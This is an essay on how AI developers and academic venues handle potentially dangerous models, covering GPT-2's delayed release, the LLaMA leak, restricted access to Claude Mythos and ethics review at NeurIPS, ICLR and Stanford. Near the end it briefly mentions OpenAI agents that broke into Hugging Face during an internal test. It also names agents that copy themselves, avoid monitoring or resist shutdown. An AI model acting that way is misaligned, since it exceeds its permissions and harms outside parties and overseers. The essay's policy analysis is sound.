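Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He described the reaction among academics who study language processing as "largely (but not exclusively) negative". The critics complained that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention.

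Howard thought that calling the model nothing special missed the point. Academic publishing in the field rewards new techniques, but a propagandist does not care about novelty. This is one of the clearer signs that academic rewards can interfere with judging a hazard. Reviewers learn to look for originality, so a familiar method on a larger scale can seem unimportant to them just when it becomes dangerous.

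Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a more careful criticism in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He agreed that software able to fabricate realistic text was a danger to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a model to invent product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He also found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried. But he considered GPT-2 a normal step forward that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two, and could not see what withholding it would achieve. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had already admitted others could copy the model and only wanted to buy time for a discussion, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one.

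Other academics were blunter. Lipton reports that Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, while Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht, the Berkeley advocate of open research, joked about it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released. Howard was undecided. He thought a release would bring misuse sooner, but that without one, fewer people could build defences or understand the threat.

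### Two students at Brown

Howard guessed that copying GPT-2 would cost another organisation $50,000 to $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had provided.

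They published the model partly so that other researchers could build on it. They also argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that if two students with no experience of language modelling could copy it, so could a great many other people. They believed, too, that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from other language models, so releasing one would help people detect such text.

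The job was harder than the students' inexperience suggests. They had the help of two co-authors at Brown, a large donation of computing time, and code they could adapt from Grover, a similar model built at the University of Washington. Grover's makers had designed it to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They had published the code but at first sent the largest version's weights only to researchers who asked. Washington's partial openness therefore made it easier for the Brown team to undo OpenAI's delay. The Brown team also tried several times to ask OpenAI about details of the model and its evaluation, without success.

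Lipton was right that many groups could build such a model, but the delay lasted longer than he or Howard might have expected. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version to the public. Hugging Face, then a small developer of language software, had also held back its large model.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own version of the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. People did, and he explained in *Addendum* that he would keep it private, although it had turned out weaker than OpenAI's. His case shows that persuasion can spread restraint, even to someone with no employer or funder to stop him. But the unilateralist's curse also applied, since a single team that disagreed was enough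 to end the delay.

GPT-2 soon became cheap to copy. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model of similar quality for $72, compared with about $43,000 for the original. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have halved about every nine months, roughly as long as OpenAI held the model back. A developer that withholds a model for longer than that relies increasingly on others choosing not to copy it.

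### Facts, values and trust

The argument over GPT-2 mixed up several disagreements. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that most of them stem from different beliefs about the world. People disagree about the risks, including the risk that secrecy will concentrate power in a few rich laboratories. They also disagree about whether restricting a release will work, which was Lipton's main objection, and about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them soon may want to practise caution on a fairly harmless model, as OpenAI did, while someone who expects them in 50 years will see little point in doing so.

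Evidence could in principle settle all of these. But if two researchers agree that a delay would prevent 1,000 frauds and hold up 50 useful papers, and one would delay while the other would publish, they have different values. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept that some people value openness so highly that they would oppose any restriction on principle, but think such cases are less common than they seem. They also point out that researchers already choose what to release, when and to whom, often for practical or commercial reasons. Few publish everything needed to repeat their work easily.

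Anandkumar's accusation was about motive, which none of these beliefs covers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) explains that motives matter because people with a stake in a model could use a cautious release policy as a loophole to suppress research that reveals a risk in it, without being held liable for censorship. They could also exaggerate the harm in work by researchers from marginalised groups to keep it hidden.

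OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, which counts against the suspicion that it only wanted to keep the model for itself. But it has since kept the weights of its flagship models private and sold access to them. Caution and commercial interest are now both reasons for the same policy, and outsiders can hardly tell which one explains it. One remedy is to let someone else choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" for this purpose, partly so that auditors who find something embarrassing do not have to fear losing access. Cornell and the other partners had no such protection, although nothing suggests that OpenAI pressured them.

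### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the most systematic way to work out whether publishing dangerous research will increase or reduce its misuse. They first ask whether attackers would have discovered the method themselves or learned it from one another. If so, publishing it does little to help them. If not, much depends on whether they can use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Attackers can also learn from defensive work, for instance by studying a detector to find out how to evade it.

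Publication therefore helps attackers of intermediate skill much more than others, because the most skilled can invent the method without help and the least skilled cannot apply it even with help. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mainly helps experts who had not thought of it, code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

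The same reasoning applies to defenders, who may already know about the danger or could easily discover it. If not, publication can warn them and bring more people to work on the problem. But this helps only if a good defence exists and people can adopt it without too much expense or effort. A company can repair its own website in an afternoon, whereas a defence that requires millions of people to change their habits may take years or never be adopted.

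Scientists often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Many arguments in the GPT-2 debate came from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software maker about a flaw privately before publishing it. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Gokaslan thought several months was too long because security researchers often wait only about one. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a model, he accepted the danger but argued that it was a reason for more openness, as in security research.

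Software flaws are an unusually favourable case for openness because a programmer can often write a fix, known as a patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches most users automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, which angered locksmiths because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some information does not help defenders at all. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, does not help anyone protect people from a nuclear bomb.

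Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the locks than to the software, because it can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. They tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not measure that fraction, and they left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which could outweigh the extra misuse.

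### Cloning a voice

Most fraudsters could not invent a method for imitating someone's voice from a recording, and many could not build a working system from a paper that describes one. But if the researchers also release a trained model with a simple interface, almost any fraudster can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals telephoned a company using a generated imitation of a chief executive's voice.

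Banks and telephone companies may already know about the danger of cloned voices, but most of their customers will not. The obvious defence is to stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity and to call back on a known number. This is easy for one finance department, but it is hard to persuade a whole country to do it, and people would lose a useful way of recognising each other. Software to detect cloned voices might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

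The factors therefore favour publishing a warning and the general findings, giving the model to people working on detection, and holding back the easy-to-use tool until banks have changed their procedures. Patients losing the ability to speak would have a strong claim to early access, and a hospital could provide it without putting the weights online.

A simple calculation shows when such a delay helps. Suppose the developer announces the method today and releases the tool after T months, that criminals could get a similar tool from somebody else after R months, and that the defence will be ready after D months. People are then exposed to attacks without a defence for:

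months of exposure = max(0, D − min(T, R))

If defenders need eight months to build a defence and the developer releases the tool at once, people are exposed for eight months. If the developer waits nine months but a rival releases a similar tool after six, the exposure falls to two months, and the developer's last three months of waiting achieve nothing. But defenders may work more slowly if they can't study the tool. If their work takes 14 months instead of eight, people are still exposed for eight months, starting six months later.

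For GPT-2, T was about nine months and R about six. Nobody had built a reliable detector by the time OpenAI released the full model, so D was longer than either. By this estimate, the delay cut people's exposure to misuse by about six months, if a good defence eventually arrives and withholding the model did not slow it down. If no good defence arrives, the delay only postponed the misuse. Either way, it gave people an early warning about machine-written text.

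### LLaMA and the limits of a private list

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to people at universities, governments, civil society groups and companies, and reviewed applications case by case. About a week later someone posted the weights online, where anyone could copy them.

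The week between the release and the leak was too short for anyone to prepare a defence. Academics lost little access, since Meta had designed the arrangement partly for them. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 turning the smallest version into a model that followed instructions. After the leak, anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms could use the weights anonymously, so the restriction held back only people who respected it, such as careful researchers whose applications Meta had refused. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

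An earlier staged release also failed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion over the internet and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Staged releases have no standard length, but research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

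Sharing weights with many people is close to publishing them. If each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak would be about 2% with four recipients and more than 99% with 1,000. A developer that wants both secrecy and wide academic access would do better to keep the weights on its own machines and let researchers use the model there, although this limits what they can study.

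### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, says that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. The main worry was hacking. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

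Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld as a general precaution because it did not know what the model would do. Anthropic could name a specific danger, that attackers would gain previously unknown ways into almost all important software.

The defence was also much clearer. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. 9to5Mac (2026) reported in June that the programme was growing to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This closely resembles the computer security practice that Shevlane and Dafoe thought suited software better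 than most of AI.

The public waited less than five months for a model of this class. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Claude Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic describes it as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 but with stronger safeguards. Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. The newer Mythos models are still limited to vetted organisations.

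After a flaw is found, somebody has to write and test a patch. Distributing the patch is easy, but many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers to produce it. If a model finds flaws faster than those people can repair them, D could be years, even for software.

Academics lost more than they did with GPT-2. None of the launch partners was a university. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, an entry in its catalogue of AI models, states that defensive cybersecurity work has priority, so a professor who wanted to test whether the model deceives users would have had a weak claim to access. Governments can also interrupt access. Lawfare reported that in June the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations once the government approved,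 according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page about the Mythos models, but researchers elsewhere had no say in this.

The restrictions also make it harder to check the reasons for them. Anthropic gains a reputation for both power and responsibility by announcing a model too dangerous to sell to everyone, which is the kind of self-interest the Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned about. Anthropic has promised to share what it learns from Glasswing, which could help show how real the danger was. Independent academics with access could provide better evidence, because they aren't selling the model.

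### GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 because the American government asked it to, according to Lawfare. Under an executive order from June, companies can voluntarily give the government access to their best models for up to 30 days before release. The restriction was temporary, and by early October the research group Epoch AI had published tests of one version, GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, academics cannot learn from any serious problem that officials found and fixed during the delay, and nobody can hold officials to account if they did nothing.

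Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data instead of limiting who could use the model. This protection is limited, because a model that is good at programming in general may be able to work out how to attack software without having read about it.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release. Academics can download and study the model, though it may be less useful for security research. But anyone else can download it too, and could try to restore the missing knowledge with further training. An advantage of removing material over delaying a release is that removal has no set end date.

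### What would show that a delay prevented harm

If nobody misuses a model after a delay, the delay may have worked, but the model may also have been harmless, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. GPT-2 did no obvious damage after its full release. Mowshowitz thinks it was harmless, though he considers the worry reasonable at the time. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic. The essay's lesson is that people can be right about a future harm but badly wrong about when it will arrive. Developers could learn more from such mistakes if they wrote down, before a delay starts, which harm they expect, who would cause it and by what date.

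To show that a delay worked, researchers would need evidence that defenders finished something before attackers got a similar tool, and that attackers later tried the method and failed. Glasswing could provide this evidence. Maintainers cannot repair every flaw at once, so some flaws will wait for reasons unrelated to their appeal to criminals, such as a volunteer's holiday. Researchers could compare flaws repaired before such models became widely available with similar flaws repaired afterwards. If attackers tried both and succeeded mainly against the flaws repaired late, the head start prevented harm. If they ignored both, the head start may not have been necessary.

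Any assessment of a restricted release should also measure its downsides. A developer could publish how many academics asked for access, how many it refused and how long the others waited. These figures would show whether the restriction was keeping out criminals or mostly the developer's critics, without revealing anything dangerous.

All of this concerns people who misuse a model. If the danger is that a general AI system will escape human control, withholding it from the public protects people only from what it might do after release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still in an internal test. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that when the technology itself is at fault, the main solution is to fix it, and that researchers could delay publication until they have done so. Evidence that such a delay had worked would be a case where the developer found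 and removed a dangerous tendency during the delay, and outside researchers later looked for it and could not find it.

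## Whether conferences and universities can review hazards themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves whether their models were too dangerous to release. Academics could instead ask their peers to judge, and most of the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed supported some review of this kind before publication. Universities already have committees that can stop an experiment, but in the United States the rules discourage those committees from considering the harm that people fear from general AI.

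### What ethics boards leave out

American universities use institutional review boards to approve federally funded research on human subjects before it starts. Under the federal rule 45 CFR 46.111, a board must check that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits, which include the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks.

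The limit stops a board from blocking a study of welfare payments because its members dislike the policy that the results might support. But in AI research, it also excludes most of what matters. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on public text and pays 50 people to rate the answers. The board might ask how much the raters earn and whether the text will upset them, but not what a stranger could do with the model. If the laboratory uses no raters, the project may never reach a board.

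SACHRP, a committee that advises the American health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to reduce risks to living people who are not subjects but whom the research is likely to expose to harm. The committee accepts that boards can overreach, but does not think this justifies ignoring bystanders. The change might cover a company whose computers an AI agent attacks during an experiment, but probably not people harmed years later because somebody used a published method.

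### NeurIPS asks authors about harm

NeurIPS tried to cover these wider effects in 2020. It required authors to discuss how their work might benefit or harm society, although those with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021).

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to its ethics advisers. It rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) maintains that ethics could not be the sole reason for a rejection that year. But since the four rejected papers had strong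 technical reviews, ethics was probably the deciding reason.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". The average statement was 169 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, but OpenAI had already built the model by then. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, just under half had spent less than an hour on their statements.

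Even short statements were a change, since almost none of the influential earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues studied had mentioned possible harm. Of the 2020 statements, 80% contained a word meaning "negative", though this is a crude measure, partly because "negative" is also a technical term.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and employment in 6%. Catastrophic harm, such as mass death or the loss of human control, was not among their themes. A few researchers may have mentioned it, since a theme required a cluster of similar remarks, but most clearly did not think of it when NeurIPS asked about consequences. Only 31 of the 300 statements said when the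 effects might arrive, usually only as "immediate" or "long-term". AI systems were much weaker in 2020, so omitting catastrophic harm was more reasonable then than it would be now.

The organisers had also given authors confusing instructions. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that NeurIPS said on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, and on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, because a harmless paper can have a bad statement, but an author in a hurry could easily have missed the difference.

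In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which it developed with dozens of researchers and experts in AI ethics (NeurIPS, 2021). One question asked whether authors had discussed their work's negative effects on society. Ashurst and colleagues noticed that this discussion now counted towards the page limit, as the 2020 statement had not. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with more experiments instead.

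### The rules in 2026

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers still includes a compulsory checklist but does not require a section on broader impacts. Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection. In the accompanying code of ethics, NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether their technology could injure or kill people, either through deliberate use or as a side effect. It also rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

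The code has separate entries for discrimination, surveillance, deception and the environment, but none for systems that escape human control. The safety entry is broad enough to cover such systems, but a reviewer would have to think of them unprompted. The code's requirements on release can also conflict. Authors should put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, but they should also share what outsiders need to reproduce and audit their work, which can include the weights. The code has no rule for choosing between the two.

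Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS advise the programme chairs, who can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to read up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July, and stressed that the process was not a punishment. When the conference had rejected papers for gross violations in the past, it had given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. But NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before or during review, so an ethics reviewer's warning may come after the paper is public, as it could at STOC.

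### Reviewers rarely flag the same paper

Ethics review depends on reviewers noticing hazards, and they do so inconsistently. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021), by Samy Bengio, Deborah Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave the same 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

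The overlap allows a rough estimate of how much both committees missed. If all the flags were correct and every paper with a problem was equally easy to spot, then:

papers with a problem ≈ (23 × 22) / 3 ≈ 169

That would be 19% of the papers, and each committee would have found about 13% of those. Three is a very small number to base an estimate on, and many flags were mistaken, so the real total may be much lower. Some reviewers flagged papers only because they disliked them. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%.

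The chairs also searched for datasets their creators had withdrawn and for work on generating faces or voices, and found problems that reviewers had missed. A search like this takes little effort and is consistent, but it finds only hazards that somebody has already listed.

Better instructions might help reviewers. In 2021, reviewers at NAACL, a conference on language processing, flagged 8% of main-track submissions, nearly three times the rate at NeurIPS. NAACL (2021) had given them a set of ethics questions and asked them to explain each flag briefly. The rate may also have been higher because language papers raise more problems than papers on the mathematics of learning. NeurIPS did not require an explanation in 2022, and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) found that 103 of the 419 main-track papers flagged that year had no apparent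 ethical issue.

NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of submissions flagged had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77% in a year. Its ethics chairs believed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers may equally have been looking less carefully, and the counts can't show which explanation is right.

### What authors do after a flag

A flag is useful only if it changes the research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether flags do so at ICLR, which publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. They found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. They then searched for later versions of those papers and found 446.

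In 217 of the 446 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing people's names from the data, adding a safety evaluation or restricting access. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

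These figures probably make review look somewhat weaker than it is. The sample leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, as well as papers that ICLR accepted after changes. Some of the flags must have been mistaken, as they were at NeurIPS, and ignoring a mistaken flag does no harm. But the team could not tell whether a flag had caused any of the 76 changes. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, and one of them described the reviewers' main criticism as "really about my presentation".

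Rejected authors also have little reason to fear being flagged at the next conference. In the NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee flagged had about an 87% chance of getting past the other without a flag. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, and to explain what they changed or why they disagreed. An independent ethics reviewer could then check the concern without telling the other reviewers about it, and the outcome would depend much less on luck.

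Conferences get better results when they can still withhold something the authors want. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected a ninth because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. The authors had already collected the data and run the experiments by then.

### Stanford's review before the grant

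From 2020, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reviewed risks at the start of a project, withholding grants from the university's researchers until they had completed an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants described the main risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explained how they would reduce them. A panel of scholars from fields such as medicine, philosophy, political science and computer science read the statements for the projects that the institute wanted to fund. The panel could approve a project, or ask for changes and discuss them with the researchers.

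Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review, described its first year in *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). The panel considered 41 proposals, asked the teams behind 16 of them to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported them all. The most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people the researchers planned to consult, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

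This is far better than the 17% at ICLR, but the two numbers measure different things. Bernstein and colleagues asked researchers for their opinion of a process that their funding had depended on, while Nishi and colleagues compared manuscripts. A researcher might count a new paragraph as an influence on the design. The Stanford study also had no comparison group, and some applicants would have improved their plans anyway. Still, the applicants had time to improve their plans because they had not yet begun the research.

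Asking early is not enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British trial in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list the risks of their projects, including risks to health, society and the environment. Most listed minor hazards such as laboratory accidents, and none addressed future effects on society. Some told interviewers they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. Stanford's panel gave every applicant access to such specialists, which may matter as much as asking early.

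Neither programme provides evidence about catastrophe. Dual use was among the Stanford panel's main concerns, but a panel that mostly sees grants for medical software or education will have little practice judging whether a system could escape control.

### GPT-4chan and Alpaca

Formal review does not cover people who work outside universities or publish without a conference. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model called GPT-4chan on more than three years of posts from a notoriously racist section of the website 4chan. He used it to run bots that posted tens of thousands of messages there without telling other users, and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that no human research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher considered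 it a prank on a website where people already expected bots and vile language.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a letter condemning the deployment, which more than 300 researchers signed. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but saw none for releasing the bots on unsuspecting people. They distinguished building a system from deploying it more clearly than NeurIPS's checklist does. But Hugging Face had blocked downloads before the letter appeared, and people who had saved the model still had it. Kilcher did not depend on a university for his living, so academic disapproval could do little to him. It may have had more effect on students, by showing them what their future employers would not tolerate.

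Almost everyone involved agreed about GPT-4chan, but academics have found it harder to agree when the researchers are respected colleagues with a serious purpose. In 2015 SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, considered a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, its committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take this as a sign that committees struggle to enforce norms that their field has not yet agreed on.

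A Stanford team that included Liang corrected itself after releasing Alpaca, an inexpensive model it built from Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. The team put a demonstration online with a filter for harmful requests and a watermark to make the output easier to recognise. About a week later it took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the inadequate filter. The code and the 52,000 training examples stayed public. The team later published the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could reconstruct the model.

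Withdrawing the web demo stopped casual users, but anyone with some programming skill and a suitable computer could still run Alpaca without the filter or the watermark. The team had removed the version it could supervise while leaving the materials for an unsupervised one available. This was defensible for a small model that often got simple facts wrong, since other academics wanted to study the method. With a more dangerous model, the team should have withheld the materials and kept the supervised demo.

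### Lists of experiments in biology

Some people want AI to copy biology, where funding comes with conditions. Since 2015 American universities with federal funding for the life sciences have had to review certain experiments on dangerous microbes and toxins. The original policy listed 15 microbes and toxins, and seven kinds of result, such as making a disease spread more easily or a vaccine less effective. If a project involved something from each list, a university committee had to assess it and agree on a plan with the funder to reduce the risk. Researchers who ignored the policy could lose their grants. The review could continue throughout the project instead of waiting for a finished paper, as it had with the H5N1 flu experiments.

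A list reduces disagreement about which projects need a review. But it omits whatever its writers did not foresee, and it leaves a lot of judgement to the people who apply it. A stricter federal review for possible pandemic viruses, introduced in 2017, had considered only three projects by early 2023. Critics thought funders were referring too few.

A broader version of the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the order that paused funding for dangerous experiments and gave officials 120 days to replace the new version. That deadline passed in September without a replacement. In July *Science* reported that the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of studies of pathogens, including some on tuberculosis. Universities that want to copy this model should therefore ask who will control the list, because a government that controls it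 can also stop useful work.

The broader version also encouraged universities, without requiring them, to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. That would apply to some biological AI, for which a list of worrying viruses already exists. General AI has no equivalent list. A funder could list warning signs, such as training an agent to copy itself onto other computers or to avoid monitoring. But safety researchers build such agents to learn how to detect them, so a match would have to lead to a discussion rather than a ban.

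### How the law treats research

Governments have mostly left universities to fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face break-in showed how easily an internal test can affect the outside world even when nobody planned a real-world test.

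These exemptions spare doctoral students from complying with a law written for commercial products. But they depend on the purpose of the work, not on how dangerous it is. A laboratory could build a hazardous model for research and have no obligations to the authorities under the Act, while a company with a harmless customer service program would still have to tell people they were talking to a machine.

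American export controls especially favour openness. They do not cover technology or software that results from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This exclusion applies only if the researchers are free to publish, so they can lose it if they accept limits on publication from a company or government for commercial or security reasons. Explaining a controlled method to a foreign student in the same laboratory might then require a licence. Researchers can still withhold a result on their own initiative. A binding agreement with an outside body to withhold it would be a more reliable restraint, but may bring legal trouble that immediate publication would avoid.

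### Cost, expertise and box-ticking

Critics of review often object first to the workload. If reviewers flagged 5% of ICLR's 60,000 submissions for 2027 and two ethics reviewers read each flagged paper, the conference would need 6,000 reviews, or 1,200 people reading five papers each. NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers in 2023, after an open call. Reviewing grants is more manageable, as Stanford needed to examine only the projects it was about to fund. But much academic AI research has no specific grant, so a funder's review would miss it.

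Review might also discourage valuable research, such as training deceptive models to test safety methods. Conferences have shown little sign of this so far, as they have rejected very few papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS accepted only 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, but reviewers had flagged some of those papers because they were poor. These figures do not capture researchers who avoided a topic altogether. Stanford's panel has been willing to support every project after discussion, which is some reassurance, but a panel that never refuses may also have little effect on a determined applicant.

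The lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Of the 105 ethics reviewers NeurIPS recruited in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, and the organisers did not list catastrophic risk as a field. Specialists in catastrophic risk exist, but many are already convinced that the danger is great, so a panel of specialists alone would not persuade other academics. On a mixed panel, they would at least have to explain their concerns to members who do not share them.

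Researchers may also treat review as a formality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned in 2020 that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, and urged researchers to consider the effects before starting. Britain's main research funder dropped its compulsory impact statements because it wanted applicants to build such thinking into their proposals. The short statements at NeurIPS and the cosmetic revisions at ICLR suggest that review does become a formality where nobody checks the answers.

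Stanford's design has the best evidence of changing research, because it combines early review with expert advice and a grant that researchers do not want to lose. But that evidence comes from one university's first year and the participants' own opinions. A funder could test the design properly by sending a random half of its successful applicants to a panel, then asking people who did not know which projects the panel had reviewed to compare the finished work. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, and could plant a few papers with known hazards, including one that would help an AI agent avoid shutdown, to count how many reviewers noticed.
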